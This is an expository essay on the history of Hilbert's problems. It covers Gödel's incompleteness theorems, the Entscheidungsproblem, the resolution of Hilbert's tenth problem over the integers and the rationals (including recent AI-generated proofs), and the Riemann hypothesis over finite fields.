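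Gödel mentioned the first theorem at a conference in Königsberg in September 1930. Von Neumann was in the audience, and in November he wrote to Gödel that he had found the second, which Gödel had already submitted for publication.

A system's proof of its own consistency would not have been very reassuring, since an inconsistent system can prove anything. The result damaged Hilbert's program because he wanted to justify strong systems by much weaker means, and if F cannot prove its own consistency, no weaker part of F can prove F consistent either. Gödel and Hilbert's assistant Paul Bernays at first left open whether some finitary methods lay outside formal systems such as F. Since about 1934, however, logicians have almost universally accepted that ordinary arithmetic can express every method that Hilbert's school had previously used as finitary.

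The theorem is not evidence that arithmetic is inconsistent, and it does not exclude a consistency proof that uses principles from outside the system. Some later results in complexity theory similarly rule out certain methods without deciding the question.

### The Entscheidungsproblem and the definition of an algorithm

Hilbert had another goal that the incompleteness theorems did not obviously rule out. In 1928 he and Ackermann posed the Entscheidungsproblem (German for "decision problem"). It asks for a procedure that decides, in finitely many steps, whether any given logical formula is universally valid, meaning true whatever its symbols stand for. "Everything either has property P or lacks it" is a simple example of a valid formula. Gödel soon proved that the valid formulas are exactly the provable ones, so such a procedure would also decide whether a formula is provable.

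Hilbert's student Heinrich Behmann compared such a procedure to the philosophers' stone, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem*. Mathematicians could use it to test whether a theorem follows from their axioms, and whether a contradiction does, which would settle consistency. Hilbert expected that a procedure existed, and he and others had found procedures for restricted classes of formulas. The English mathematician G. H. Hardy expected that there was none and was glad, because a mechanical method for every problem would put mathematicians out of work. Von Neumann also doubted that a procedure existed, but admitted in 1927 that he had no idea how to prove that there was none.

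A negative answer was difficult to prove because nobody had defined "procedure", and the proof had to cover all possible procedures, including those nobody had thought of. A positive answer would have required only one procedure that everybody recognized as mechanical.

In 1936 Alonzo Church in Princeton and Alan Turing in Cambridge each gave a definition of mechanical calculation. Church defined the mechanically calculable functions as those computable by repeated substitution in a symbolic notation called the lambda calculus. Turing analysed what a clerk does when calculating with pencil and paper, and based an imaginary machine on it. The machine has a tape divided into squares and a finite table of instructions. At each step it reads one square, and the table determines what it writes, which way it moves and which instruction comes next.

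Turing proved that the two definitions pick out the same functions. The claim that these are all the functions anyone can calculate by a mechanical method is now called the Church–Turing thesis. Nobody can prove it in the ordinary sense, because it equates an informal idea with a formal one. The American logician Emil Post objected that Church had presented it as a definition when it was a hypothesis that needed continual testing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) reports that Gödel thought Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory" and was convinced only by Turing's analysis.

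Today the best-known proof of the negative answer uses the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Suppose an algorithm H always decides this correctly. Then we can write a program D that takes the text of any program p and uses H to find out whether p stops when its input is its own text. D runs forever if H answers yes and stops if H answers no. When D is run on its own text, it therefore stops exactly if H answers that it does not. So H gives a wrong answer about D, and no such algorithm can exist. Koymans and Pagano (2026), in *Hilbert's tenth problem for finitely generated rings*, trace this kind of argument back to Cantor. Given any list of sets D₁, D₂, D₃, …, he formed the set of all n that do not belong to Dₙ, which differs from every set on the list.

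For any program and input, one can write a logical statement whose premises describe the program's rules and starting position, and whose conclusion is that the program stops. The statement is provable if and only if the program stops. An algorithm for the Entscheidungsproblem would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Mathematicians later used a similar reduction to show that no algorithm decides which integer equations have solutions.

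Hilbert and Ackermann removed their prediction of a positive answer from the 1938 edition of their book. In 1965 Martin Davis pointed out that Gödel's first theorem was already enough to give the negative answer, although nobody saw this at the time. Church and Turing's work led to much more than that answer, because Turing had also described a universal machine, which stores the instructions of any other machine on its tape and carries them out. Almost every modern computer follows this basic plan.

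### What survived

In 1936 the German logician Gerhard Gentzen proved that Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for whole numbers, is consistent. A modern version of his method starts with a supposed proof of a contradiction and transforms it step by step into a simpler kind of proof. Each stage has a lower weight than the one before. If weights cannot fall forever, the process ends in a proof so simple that it plainly cannot lead to a contradiction.

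Single numbers are too simple to serve as weights. Zach first illustrates a richer ordering with pairs of numbers, in which the first number counts for more. From (2, 1) one can go down to (2, 0) and then to (1, 1,000,000). Nobody can say in advance how many steps a descent will take, but it must end because the first number can fall only twice. Gentzen needed a far longer ordering, whose length logicians call ε₀. If ω is the length of the sequence 0, 1, 2, …, then ε₀ is the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Each weight is still a finite expression, and a simple computation determines which of two is smaller.

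Peano arithmetic can prove that there is no endless descent in the natural orderings shorter than ε₀, but it cannot prove this for the ordering of length ε₀. Gentzen had therefore found exactly how much induction of this type the proof needs. Logicians disagree about whether the principle is finitary. Gentzen called it indisputable and Gaisi Takeuti also defended it, while William Tait influentially argued that finitary reasoning ends at ω^ω, far below ε₀. Zach thinks that the weights themselves are unobjectionable and that only the claim that they cannot decrease forever is in doubt.

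The same principle explains why Peano arithmetic cannot prove some natural statements. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way. The first step changes every 2 to a 3 and subtracts 1, the second changes every 3 to a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. Starting from 4 = 2², this gives 3³ − 1 = 26, then 41, then 60, and the numbers keep rising for an immense number of steps. In 1944 Reuben Goodstein proved that every such sequence eventually reaches 0. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that Peano arithmetic cannot prove this.

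Gentzen's work began modern proof theory, in which logicians compare systems by the principles needed to prove them consistent. Harvey Friedman and Stephen Simpson developed a related field, reverse mathematics, the study of which axioms a theorem requires. Researchers first prove the theorem from certain axioms and then, where possible, derive those axioms from the theorem. Simpson regarded some of the results as partial realizations of Hilbert's program. One system he studied, WKL₀, includes a principle about infinite trees and is strong enough to prove the Hahn–Banach theorem, a central result of functional analysis. Yet if WKL₀ proves that for every number x there is a number y that passes some mechanical check, a much weaker system proves it too. Tait argues that this weaker system captures exactly what is finitary. For statements of this form, finitary methods justify the infinite ones,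 as Hilbert had hoped.

How much of mathematics is covered depends on how strictly one reads "finitary". Sieg (1998), in *Proof theory*, reports that mathematicians can develop most of classical analysis in theories that add no new theorems about whole numbers to first-order arithmetic or to parts of it. But full first-order arithmetic already goes beyond what Hilbert meant by "finitary".

Other logicians use the tools to obtain new theorems from existing proofs, rather than to justify the proofs as Hilbert intended. In the 1950s Georg Kreisel asked what more we learn from a proof than that its theorem is true. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, for instance, also shows that after any prime p there is another no larger than p! + 1. In many proofs such information is hidden. Ulrich Kohlenbach, who developed the field now called proof mining, extracts it with transformations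 from proof theory. In 1993 he took a classical proof that a continuous function has only one best approximation by polynomials of a given degree, and obtained from it explicit estimates of how close a nearly optimal polynomial must be to the best one.

The other half of the program, formalization, has succeeded on a scale that Hilbert could hardly have expected. Around 1940 Max Newman wrote to Turing, his former student, that he found it hard to see the point of formal systems unless it was to find proofs that a machine can check. Lean now checks such proofs routinely. Koymans and Pagano write that such tools and AI have kept the aim of mechanizing mathematics very much alive. Undecidability rules out a computer program that always gives the right answer, but not one that finds many proofs. Lean checks that a theorem follows from certain axioms, but it does not establish that the axioms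 are consistent. Mathematicians have largely done without the guarantee of consistency that Hilbert considered urgent, and rely instead on long experience with the axioms.

### Did Gödel end the program?

Most logicians think Gödel showed that the original program was impossible. Zach (2005), in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*, agrees but credits the program with many partial successes. Craig Smoryński argued that the first theorem alone is enough to show the program was impossible. Hilbert wanted every elementary statement provable by infinite methods to have a finitary proof as well. Gödel's sentence G is a counterexample, because stronger mathematics can prove it and finitary mathematics cannot.

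The philosopher Michael Detlefsen replied to Smoryński that infinite methods may go beyond finitary results as long as they don't conflict with them. He also disputed the usual reading of the second theorem, arguing that Gödel had shown only that F cannot prove one particular formula expressing its consistency, and that F may be able to prove others. One such formula uses a modified definition of proof, in which a proof counts only if no proof of the opposite statement has a smaller code. If F is consistent, the same statements are provable under this definition, but F can now prove that 0 = 1 has no proof that counts.

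The example is correct, but it seems to get consistency too easily, because the definition of a proof already excludes the worst case. It is also doubtful that Hilbert would have accepted such notions of provability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the program. Detlefsen's reply to Smoryński is stronger, since an instrument can be reliable without being dispensable, but it still doesn't give Hilbert a finitary proof that the instrument is reliable. The debate is not quite over, because some recent authors, building on work by Sergei Artemov, defend a "partial finitism" that they consider compatible with both Gödel's theorem and Hilbert's later views.

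The failure was productive because Hilbert had stated his goal exactly enough for someone to refute it. He never fully defined "finitary", but this mattered little because Gödel's theorem excludes every method that the system itself can express. If Hilbert had asked only for "secure foundations", his followers could have answered Gödel by redefining security. His more exact goal let Gentzen ask precisely what had to be added to finitary methods to prove consistency, and let Simpson ask how much of the program could be saved.

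Hilbert deserves only part of the credit for this. Post, working in the United States, had apparently found an early form of incompleteness by 1922 while studying Russell's logical system, though he did not publish it at the time. His discovery and Gödel's both required an exact formal system, but probably not Hilbert's list.

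## The tenth problem and the limits of algorithms, 1900 to 2026

The undecidable questions of 1936 concerned logical formulas and imaginary machines, so a number theorist could reasonably ignore them. Hilbert's tenth problem gave logicians a way to find out whether ordinary mathematics contains undecidable questions too. The problem concerns Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations with integer coefficients, to be solved in whole numbers. Hilbert asked mathematicians "to devise a process" that determines, in a finite number of operations, whether any given Diophantine equation has a solution. He evidently took for granted that such a process exists.

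The definition of an algorithm came from work on the Entscheidungsproblem, and logicians applied it to the tenth problem only afterwards. Post wrote in 1944 that the problem was begging for a proof of unsolvability. By 1950 his former student Davis was working on it, as was Julia Robinson in California. The dream of settling all of mathematics by a mechanical method had proved impossible, but a method for equations was still conceivable. Peter Koymans described the tenth problem to Quanta Magazine (2025) as "a very natural version of that dream".

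### Why searching is not enough

Miller (2019), in *HTP for Subrings of Q*, illustrates the difficulty with sums of three cubes of integers, which may be negative. The number 29 is easy, because 29 = 1³ + 1³ + 3³. For 30, the solution he gives involves numbers of up to ten digits. There is no solution for 31 or 32, because a cube leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 8 on division by 9, so three cubes can never add up to a number with remainder 4 or 5. Nobody knew whether 33 had a solution until March 2019, when Andrew Booker found one with 16-digit numbers.

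A computer can try all combinations of whole numbers in turn, and it will eventually find a solution if one exists. If none exists, the search runs forever without revealing that. Hilbert's process would have to identify every equation that has no solution, as division by 9 does for 31 and 32.

### Diophantine sets and listable sets

A set of whole numbers is Diophantine if some polynomial equation in n and further unknowns has a whole-number solution exactly when n belongs to the set. The composite numbers are an example, with the equation n = (a + 2)(b + 2), where a and b may be 0, 1, 2 and so on. For n = 15, a = 1 and b = 3 is a solution, while n = 7 has none. Every non-negative whole number is a sum of four squares, so we can build the requirement that a and b are not negative into the equation by replacing a with p² + q² + r² + s², and b likewise with four new unknowns.

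A set is listable if a computer program can print its members, in any order and perhaps without ever finishing. Every Diophantine set is listable, since a program can try all values of n and the unknowns and print n whenever the equation holds. If we number all programs, the numbers of those that eventually stop also form a listable set, since we can run the programs side by side and print each one's number when it stops. Turing's work shows that no algorithm can decide whether a given program's number belongs to this set.

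Around 1950 Davis conjectured that every listable set is Diophantine. If he was right, some polynomial equation would have a solution exactly when program number n stops, and the process Hilbert asked for would solve the halting problem. The conjecture was bold because for some listable sets, such as the primes, it is hard to see what the equation could be. The equation for composite numbers doesn't provide one, since n is prime when that equation has *no* solution.

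A program can also run for any number of steps, but an equation has a fixed number of unknowns. Davis, Hilary Putnam and Robinson overcame this by packing the record of a computation into a few very large numbers, much as the digits 3, 1 and 4 fit into 314. Picking out the digit in position i requires the power 10^i, where i is unknown. In 1961 they proved that every listable set has an equation if unknowns may also appear as exponents.

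The remaining step was to express exponentiation by a polynomial equation. Robinson had already shown that it would be enough to find any Diophantine relation between two numbers in which one grew roughly exponentially with the other. Nobody found such a relation for 20 years, and according to the survey by Koymans and Pagano, many mathematicians doubted that there was one. Kreisel, who reviewed the 1961 paper, thought it implausible that a fixed number of unknowns could suffice for all Diophantine problems, as Davis's conjecture implies.

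### The Pell equation

In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, a 22-year-old in Leningrad, found the missing relation in the Fibonacci numbers. Later versions of his proof use Pell equations, such as x² − 3y² = 1. Its solutions in positive whole numbers all come from the smallest one, x = 2 and y = 1. If one multiplies out (2 + √3)ⁿ, the result has the form xₙ + yₙ√3, and this gives the nth solution. For instance, (2 + √3)² = 7 + 4√3, and 7² − 3 × 4² = 1. The y-values begin

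1, 4, 15, 56, 209, 780, 2911, 10864

and each is about 3.7 times the one before, so they grow exponentially. The equation can confirm that 56 is on the list, but not that it is the fourth value. To get an exponential relation, one has to recover the position n from the value yₙ.

Matiyasevich's key was a rule about divisibility: yₘ² divides yₙ exactly when m·yₘ divides n. Take m = 2, so that yₘ = 4. Then 16 should divide yₙ exactly when 8 divides n. It does divide the 8th value, since 10864 = 16 × 679, but it does not divide the 4th, which is 56. (The survey by Koymans and Pagano omits the factor m, and 56 is a counterexample to the rule as printed there.)

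The proof of the rule is short if we assume that yₘ divides yₙ exactly when m divides n. If n = mk, raising xₘ + yₘ√3 to the power k gives yₙ = k·xₘ^(k−1)·yₘ plus terms divisible by yₘ³. So yₘ² divides yₙ exactly when yₘ divides k·xₘ^(k−1). But xₘ and yₘ have no common factor, because any such factor would divide xₘ² − 3yₘ², which equals 1. So the condition is that yₘ divides k, which makes n a multiple of m·yₘ.

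A polynomial equation can express divisibility, as in yₙ = t·yₘ², so it can now constrain the position n. A second Pell equation gives the position itself. For x² − 120y² = 1, the y-values begin 1, 22, 483, 10604, 232805, and their last digits are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. In general, the y-values of x² − (a² − 1)y² = 1 leave the same remainders as 1, 2, 3, … on division by a − 1. For any given position, if a is large enough, the remainder equals the position. The divisibility rule then makes it possible to force the positions in the two sequences to agree.

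Matiyasevich's result completed the proof of the Davis–Putnam–Robinson–Matiyasevich theorem, that the Diophantine sets are exactly the listable sets. This confirmed Davis's conjecture and showed that the process Hilbert asked for cannot exist.

### What the theorem implies

Since the primes are listable, there is a polynomial P in n and other unknowns that can equal 0 exactly when n is prime. If all the variables are positive whole numbers, the positive values of the polynomial n(1 − P²) are exactly the primes. When P = 0, its value is n, which is prime. Otherwise P² is at least 1, so the value is 0 or negative. In 1976 James Jones and three colleagues wrote out such a polynomial in full, with 26 variables.

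The theorem also turns famous conjectures into single equations. A program can search the even numbers for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, so some Diophantine equation has a solution if and only if the conjecture is false. Poonen (2010), in *Undecidability in number theory*, notes that the theorem also gives such an equation for the Riemann hypothesis, and we have known since November 2026 that this equation has no solution. Another program can search for a contradiction in a given axiom system. If the system is consistent, the corresponding equation has no solution, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the system cannot prove this. Hilbert's process would have settled all these questions mechanically, so he was asking for far more than the wording of the tenth problem suggests.

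The negative answer rules out only an algorithm that works for every equation. With one unknown, an algorithm is easy to find, and the survey by Koymans and Pagano reports a widespread belief that one also exists for two. *Ten unknowns for Hilbert's tenth problem over the integers* (2026) proves undecidability for ten unknowns, improving on the previous record of eleven. The cases from two to nine unknowns remain open, and number theorists still develop algorithms for special classes of equations.

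Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, thinks that Hilbert probably meant the tenth problem to stimulate number theory and that it did so to some extent, although the proof used number theory that was clever rather than deep. That seems fair for the work up to 1970, but the attempts to extend the theorem to other number systems required much deeper number theory.

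### Other kinds of integers

A problem that is undecidable over the integers can become decidable over a larger number system. Tarski found an algorithm that decides whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in real numbers, and there is one for the complex numbers too.

To prove undecidability in a larger system, mathematicians usually look for a Diophantine definition of the integers inside it. Poonen (2003) explains why, using the rational numbers as an example. With such a definition, one can add to any Diophantine equation a copy of the defining equation for each unknown, which forces that unknown to be an integer. The combined equations have a solution in rational numbers exactly when the original equation has one in integers. An algorithm for the rationals would therefore solve the tenth problem.

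Every number field has its own integers, which form its ring of integers. In the field of numbers a + b√2 with a and b rational, these are the numbers where a and b are ordinary integers. By 1980 Jan Denef had adapted the Pell argument to many such rings, but it did not work for the rest.

An elliptic curve, with an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, replaced the Pell equation. The line through two points of the curve meets it in a third point, which gives a way to add points. From one point P we get 2P, 3P and so on. The rank of the curve is the number of independent points needed, together with a finite set of other points, to generate every point. If the rank is 1, the multiples of P can play the role of the Pell solutions.

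Poonen proved in 2002 that this works for the ring of integers of a number field K if some elliptic curve has rank 1 over both the rationals and K. Gunther Cornelissen, Thanases Pheidas and Karim Zahidi found the same result independently. Alexandra Shlapentokh and Poonen each showed that any positive rank is enough, as long as it is the same over both fields. Shlapentokh later reduced the problem for all number fields to the case where one field is formed from another by adding a single square root. She also showed that in this case abelian varieties can be used in place of elliptic curves, their lower-dimensional relatives.

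These reductions turned the question about algorithms into one about ranks, which are hard to compute. In 2010 Barry Mazur and Karl Rubin found suitable curves by assuming that the Tate–Shafarevich groups of elliptic curves are finite. Koymans and Pagano (2025) removed this assumption in *Hilbert's tenth problem via additive combinatorics*, first released in 2024. They built each curve around a point chosen in advance, which guaranteed that its rank was positive. They could then show that the larger field adds no independent points if four expressions, d, c − a₁d, c − a₂d and c − a₃d, were all prime. Wataru Kai's extension of Green and Tao's work on primes provides such values of c and d. Methods that grew out of Erdős and Turán's question about evenly spaced numbers therefore helped to settle the question about algorithms.

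About two months later, Alpöge, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Rank stability in quadratic extensions and Hilbert's tenth problem*, gave an independent proof using abelian varieties. They needed solutions of a linear equation in three primes, which can be obtained by the method Ivan Vinogradov developed in 1937 for an easier relative of Goldbach's conjecture. By a theorem of Kirsten Eisenträger, either proof also covers every infinite, finitely generated ring. The work also led to progress on elliptic curves. After the 2024 preprint, Koymans and Pagano, and independently David Zywina, proved for the first time that every number field has an elliptic curve of rank 1. Poonen has since given another proof of the key reduction, in *Rank stability makes rings of integers Diophantine*.

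### The rational numbers

The rational numbers were the most prominent case still open. The Pell argument relies on divisibility, which is a Diophantine condition among whole numbers because "a divides b" means that b = at for some whole number t. The argument fails for rational numbers because every nonzero rational number divides every other.

Other work gave reasons to think that the integers have no Diophantine definition in the rationals. Robinson had defined the integers in the rationals in 1949, but her formula mixes "there is" with "for all". In *Defining ℤ in ℚ* (2016), Jochen Koenigsmann showed that the rationals that are not integers form a Diophantine set. But he also proved that the integers do not form one if a strong variant of the Bombieri–Lang conjecture about rational solutions is true. A conjecture that Mazur published in 1992 also implies that they do not.

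Pheidas nevertheless published a plan of attack in 2000, in a paper whose title modestly begins "An effort to prove". It relies on an equation that detects something about denominators. Bhargava and Burungale (2026), in *A Diophantine definition of ℤ in ℚ*, use this one:

(1 − c)(s⁴ − c²)(t⁴ − c²) = z²

If the equation has a rational solution s, t, z for a given c, then the denominator of c in lowest terms must be a perfect square. Suppose some prime p divides the denominator exactly once. Then p also divides the denominator of 1 − c exactly once. It divides the denominator of c² twice, but the power of p in s⁴ is always a multiple of 4, so the two cannot cancel, and s⁴ − c² contains p to an even power. The same is true of t⁴ − c². The left side therefore contains p to an odd power, so it cannot be a square. The same argument works if p divides the denominator any odd number of times.

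This test makes it possible to express divisibility again. Suppose that p divides r exactly once and that (u − v)²/r has a square denominator. The fraction contains p to an odd power, so p cannot divide the denominator and must therefore divide the numerator of u − v. A polynomial equation can thus force the rational numbers u and v to agree modulo p.

The rest of the plan resembles the argument for the integers. On an elliptic curve of rank 1, the point nP represents the integer n. The test is used to require that a rational number t agree with n modulo many primes at once. All these primes then divide the numerator of t − n. If their product is larger than the absolute value of the numerator, the numerator must be zero, so t equals n.

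*Why should ℤ be Diophantine in ℚ?* (Kozachinskiy, Pasten and Vidaux, 2026) carries this out in a few pages by assuming three standard conjectures, which show where the difficulties lie. The first, that part of each Tate–Shafarevich group is finite, ensures that every integer passes the denominator test. The second, the abc conjecture, relates the size of numbers to the primes that divide them, and is used to show that the product of primes is large enough. The third, Dickson's conjecture, is used to find many related primes at once.

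The proof by OpenAI's model uses none of the three assumptions. It appeared on 6 October 2026, in the release described in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In two companion preprints, the model proved new theorems about elliptic curves and modularity (a link between equations and highly symmetric functions). These theorems replace the finiteness assumption and lead to an exponentially weaker substitute for abc. A version of the Green–Tao theorem replaces Dickson's conjecture. Kozachinskiy and colleagues point out that the main preprint uses Pheidas's test, and even denotes it by the letter Φ, without citing him.

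OpenAI proved that no algorithm can decide whether a polynomial equation has rational solutions, but did not define the integers by an equation. Two AI-generated preprints gave such a definition on 5 November. S. Farhangi's took OpenAI's papers as given, while Elliot Glazer's was self-contained. Later that month Ashay Burungale posted a more readable proof, and Manjul Bhargava is now its co-author. The proof is inspired by OpenAI's approach but replaces both of OpenAI's new theorems with results other mathematicians had obtained by 2023. It also uses the Green–Tao theorem, with the polynomial (X² − 1)(X² − 9)(X² − 25). The polynomial's six factors, from X − 5 to X + 5, are evenly spaced, so after clearing denominators, a run of evenly spaced primes can make all six prime at once.

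The last step of Bhargava and Burungale's proof is elementary. A non-integer fraction with denominator n lies at least 1/n away from every integer. They construct equations that have a solution only if the given rational number lies in an interval shorter than 1/n that contains an integer. If the equations have a solution, the number must be that integer.

Pasten and Vidaux (2026), in *On Hilbert's tenth problem for number fields*, assessed the three proofs on 19 November. As far as they knew, nobody had yet verified OpenAI's proof, and several researchers were still checking Glazer's. They thought it was safe to assume that Burungale's was complete, and one complete proof is enough to establish the theorem.

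The result refutes the conjectures that contradicted it. Mazur had conjectured that the rational solutions of a system of equations, together with the points they approach, always form a finite number of connected pieces. In the equation that defines the integers, one coordinate takes every integer value and no other, so the solutions form infinitely many pieces. The strong variant of the Bombieri–Lang conjecture that Koenigsmann assumed must also be false. Pasten and his co-authors report that the result refutes one of his own conjectures too.

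Judging from the table of contents of OpenAI's preprint, Gasarch suspects that the proof uses deep mathematics and that the problem led to the kind of number theory Hilbert would have wanted. The history supports him, though it happened through an extension of the problem that Hilbert never posed. Pheidas's plan also shows that a research program can be useful long before anyone completes it. He had identified most of the right ingredients 26 years earlier, but lacked the theorems needed to combine them.

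Others built on the result within weeks. A later version of Glazer's preprint, with five co-authors, defines the integers by an equation with 221 unknowns besides the number being tested. In *ℤ is diophantine over ℚ with 26 unknowns*, Sun (2026) cut this to 26, or 16 if the abc conjecture holds. *On Hilbert's tenth problem over quadratic fields* (2026) extends undecidability to the fields formed by adding √2, √3 or √6 to the rationals.

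Pasten and Vidaux treat every field of numbers of the form a + b√d, assuming the abc conjecture over that field. They use a denominator test to make a + b√d agree with some rational number modulo many primes. Its conjugate a − b√d then agrees with the same rational number, so all these primes divide the difference, 2b√d. With finitely many exceptions, their product is too large for this unless b = 0, so the original number is rational. The test picks out rational numbers within the field, and the November theorem picks out the integers among those. Their argument also covers any other number field over which some elliptic curve has the same positive rank as over the rational numbers, again assuming abc. Sun conjectures that the integers have a Diophantine definition in every number field.

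## The Riemann hypothesis over finite fields, an easier version solved by 1974

It is easier to decide whether an equation has solutions over the real numbers than over the integers. The Riemann hypothesis, part of Hilbert's eighth problem, also becomes easier when one changes the number system. Mathematicians proved a version of it for curves over finite fields in the 1940s and for equations in any number of variables by 1974. This version is probably the most productive toy analogue in mathematics, but nobody has been able to use it to prove the original hypothesis, which is still open.

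### The original hypothesis

Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, in a short paper about counting primes. It concerns the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1/1^s + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …

Leonhard Euler had found that this sum equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − p^(−s)), for each prime p. Dunn (2026) explains in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* that the factor for 2 accounts for the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the factor for 3 accounts for 1, 3, 9 and so on. Multiplying all the factors produces every whole number exactly once. This is why a function defined using all the whole numbers can reveal something about primes.

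For real s, the sum has a finite value only if s is greater than 1, but Riemann extended the function to all complex numbers except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and also at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all these other zeros lie on one vertical line in the complex plane. If Re(s) stands for the real part of s (the a in a + bi), it reads:

if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not a negative even integer, then Re(s) = 1/2.

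Riemann also found an exact formula for the number of primes up to x, and *An essay on the Riemann Hypothesis* (Connes, 2015) starts from it. The formula's main term is Li(x), the area under the curve 1/log t from 0 to x. Each zero adds a correction that oscillates as x grows, with size roughly x to the power of the zero's real part. The zeros come in pairs, s and 1 − s, so if one has a real part below 1/2, its partner's is above 1/2. The hypothesis therefore means that the corrections are as small as they can be, about √x.

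There are 78,498 primes below one million, while Li(1,000,000) is about 78,628, which is 130 too many. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error here is less than 550. The hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that the error in Li(x) never exceeds some constant times √x · log x.

### Polynomials in place of whole numbers

A finite field is a number system with finitely many elements in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. The field of five elements consists of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and one replaces every result by its remainder after dividing by 5, so 3 + 4 = 2 and 2 × 3 = 1.

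Polynomials with coefficients in this field behave much like whole numbers. One can divide them with a remainder, and each factors in essentially one way into polynomials that do not factor further. These play the role of primes. The size of a whole number n equals the number of possible remainders on division by n. By the same rule, a polynomial of degree d has size 5^d.

Primes are much easier to count here. There are 25 polynomials of the form x² + bx + c. Of these, 15 are products of two factors of the form x + r, which leaves 10 primes. The main term in degree n, corresponding to Li(x), is 5ⁿ/n, which is 12.5 for n = 2. The error is 2.5, or half of √25. There are 5^d polynomials of degree d with leading coefficient 1, and each contributes 5^(−ds) to the zeta function, which is therefore a geometric series equal to 1/(1 − 5^(1−s)). This is never zero, so the hypothesis holds trivially.

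The Riemann hypothesis becomes nontrivial when one adds a square root to the system, much as number theorists add √2 to the rationals. Adding a square root of x³ + x + 1, for example, gives the functions on the curve y² = x³ + x + 1. Emil Artin defined zeta functions for such systems in his 1921 thesis, and Friedrich Karl Schmidt extended the definition. One can study a curve's zeta function by counting its points.

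### A curve with nine points

Let q be the number of elements in the finite field, and let Nₙ be the number of points on the curve with coordinates in the larger field of qⁿ elements. Milne (2015), in *The Riemann Hypothesis over Finite Fields*, defines the zeta function of the curve in a way that amounts to

Z(T) = exp(N₁T + N₂T²/2 + N₃T³/3 + …), with T = q^(−s).

For a smooth curve with its points at infinity included, this equals P(T)/((1 − T)(1 − qT)), where P is a polynomial of degree 2g. Here g is the genus of the curve, the number of holes in the surface that the equation describes over the complex numbers.

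One example is the curve y² = x³ + x + 1 over the field of five elements, where the squares are 0, 1 and 4. The right-hand side equals 1 for x = 0, 2 and 3, and 4 for x = 4, so each of these x-values gives two values of y. For x = 1 it equals 3, which is not a square, so there is no solution. That makes eight points, and the point at infinity brings the total to N₁ = 9.

A straight line over this field, with its point at infinity, has six points. The error term for the curve is a = 6 − 9 = −3. The genus is 1, and in this case

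P(T) = 1 − aT + 5T² = 1 + 3T + 5T² = (1 − αT)(1 − βT),

so α + β = −3 and αβ = 5. The numbers α and β are the solutions of z² + 3z + 5 = 0. Its discriminant is 9 − 20 = −11, which is negative, so α and β are complex conjugates with the same absolute value. Since their product is 5, this value is √5. The zeta function is zero when 5^s equals α or β. The absolute value of 5^s is 5 to the power Re(s), so every zero has Re(s) = 1/2, as the hypothesis requires.

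If |a| were larger than 2√5, which is about 4.47, the discriminant a² − 20 would be positive, and α and β would be different real numbers with product 5. They could not both have absolute value √5, so the hypothesis would fail. For this curve, the Riemann hypothesis is therefore equivalent to |a| ≤ 2√5, which means that the curve has between 2 and 10 points.

The count of 9 also determines all the others, because Nₙ = 5ⁿ + 1 − (αⁿ + βⁿ). Since α² + β² = (−3)² − 2 × 5 = −1, the curve has 27 points over the field of 25 elements. For a curve of genus g, the hypothesis holds exactly when Nₙ differs from qⁿ + 1 by at most 2g√(qⁿ) for every n.

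### Hasse's and Weil's proofs

Helmut Hasse proved the hypothesis for all curves of genus 1 in the 1930s. His second proof uses the addition of points on such a curve and the Frobenius map F, which raises each coordinate to the power q and fixes a point exactly when its coordinates lie in the field of q elements. For integers m and n, the map that sends a point P to mP − nF(P) has degree m² − amn + qn². The degree is roughly the number of points the map sends to the same place. On the nine-point curve it is m² + 3mn + 5n², and m = n = 1 gives 9, the number of points that F fixes.

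A degree cannot be negative, but if a² were greater than 4q, the equation x² − ax + q = 0 would have two real solutions, and any fraction m/n between them would give a negative degree. So a² is at most 4q, which is the Riemann hypothesis in this case.

The French mathematician André Weil announced a proof for curves of every genus in a three-page note in 1940. He was in a military prison for failing to report for duty, and the proof depended on an "important lemma" that he had not proved. Milne recounts that Weil later said publication would normally have seemed very premature, but that in April 1940 nobody could be sure of a tomorrow. In 1941 Weil announced a more elementary argument.

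It takes place on the surface C × C, whose points are pairs of points on the curve C. The pairs (P, P) form one curve on this surface, called the diagonal, and the pairs (P, F(P)) form another, called the graph of F. The two curves meet exactly where F(P) = P, so N₁ is the number of their intersections. Italian geometers had studied a quantity, the defect, that one can compute for any curve on such a surface from its intersection numbers, and had shown that it is never negative. For m copies of the diagonal together with n copies of the graph, the defect is

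2gm² − 2(N₁ − q − 1)mn + 2gqn².

Since this expression is never negative, N₁ differs from q + 1 by at most 2g√q. For genus 1, the expression is essentially twice Hasse's.

But the Italians had worked over the complex numbers, and their proofs did not cover finite fields. Weil therefore rebuilt the foundations of algebraic geometry in three books published between 1946 and 1948. In 1958 Arthur Mattuck and John Tate gave a much simpler proof of the inequality. Grothendieck tried to work out how far their method reached and found that the inequality follows from a theorem about all surfaces. *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) treats this as a model of how mathematics matures, with standard theorems replacing special constructions.

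### The Weil conjectures

In 1949 Weil conjectured that something similar holds for systems of polynomial equations in any number of variables, if their solutions form a smooth shape with its points at infinity included. The zeta function should be a ratio of polynomials and have a symmetry like that of Riemann's. Their degrees should match the number of holes of each dimension in the corresponding shape over the complex numbers. The last part of the conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, is that the numbers that take the place of α and β have absolute value q^(i/2), where i is the dimension of the hole.

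For the nine-point curve, the complex shape is the surface of a doughnut, which has two independent loops, corresponding to α and β. A formula from topology counts the fixed points of a map by adding and subtracting the map's effects on holes of each dimension. For F it gives 1 − (α + β) + 5 = 1 + 3 + 5 = 9.

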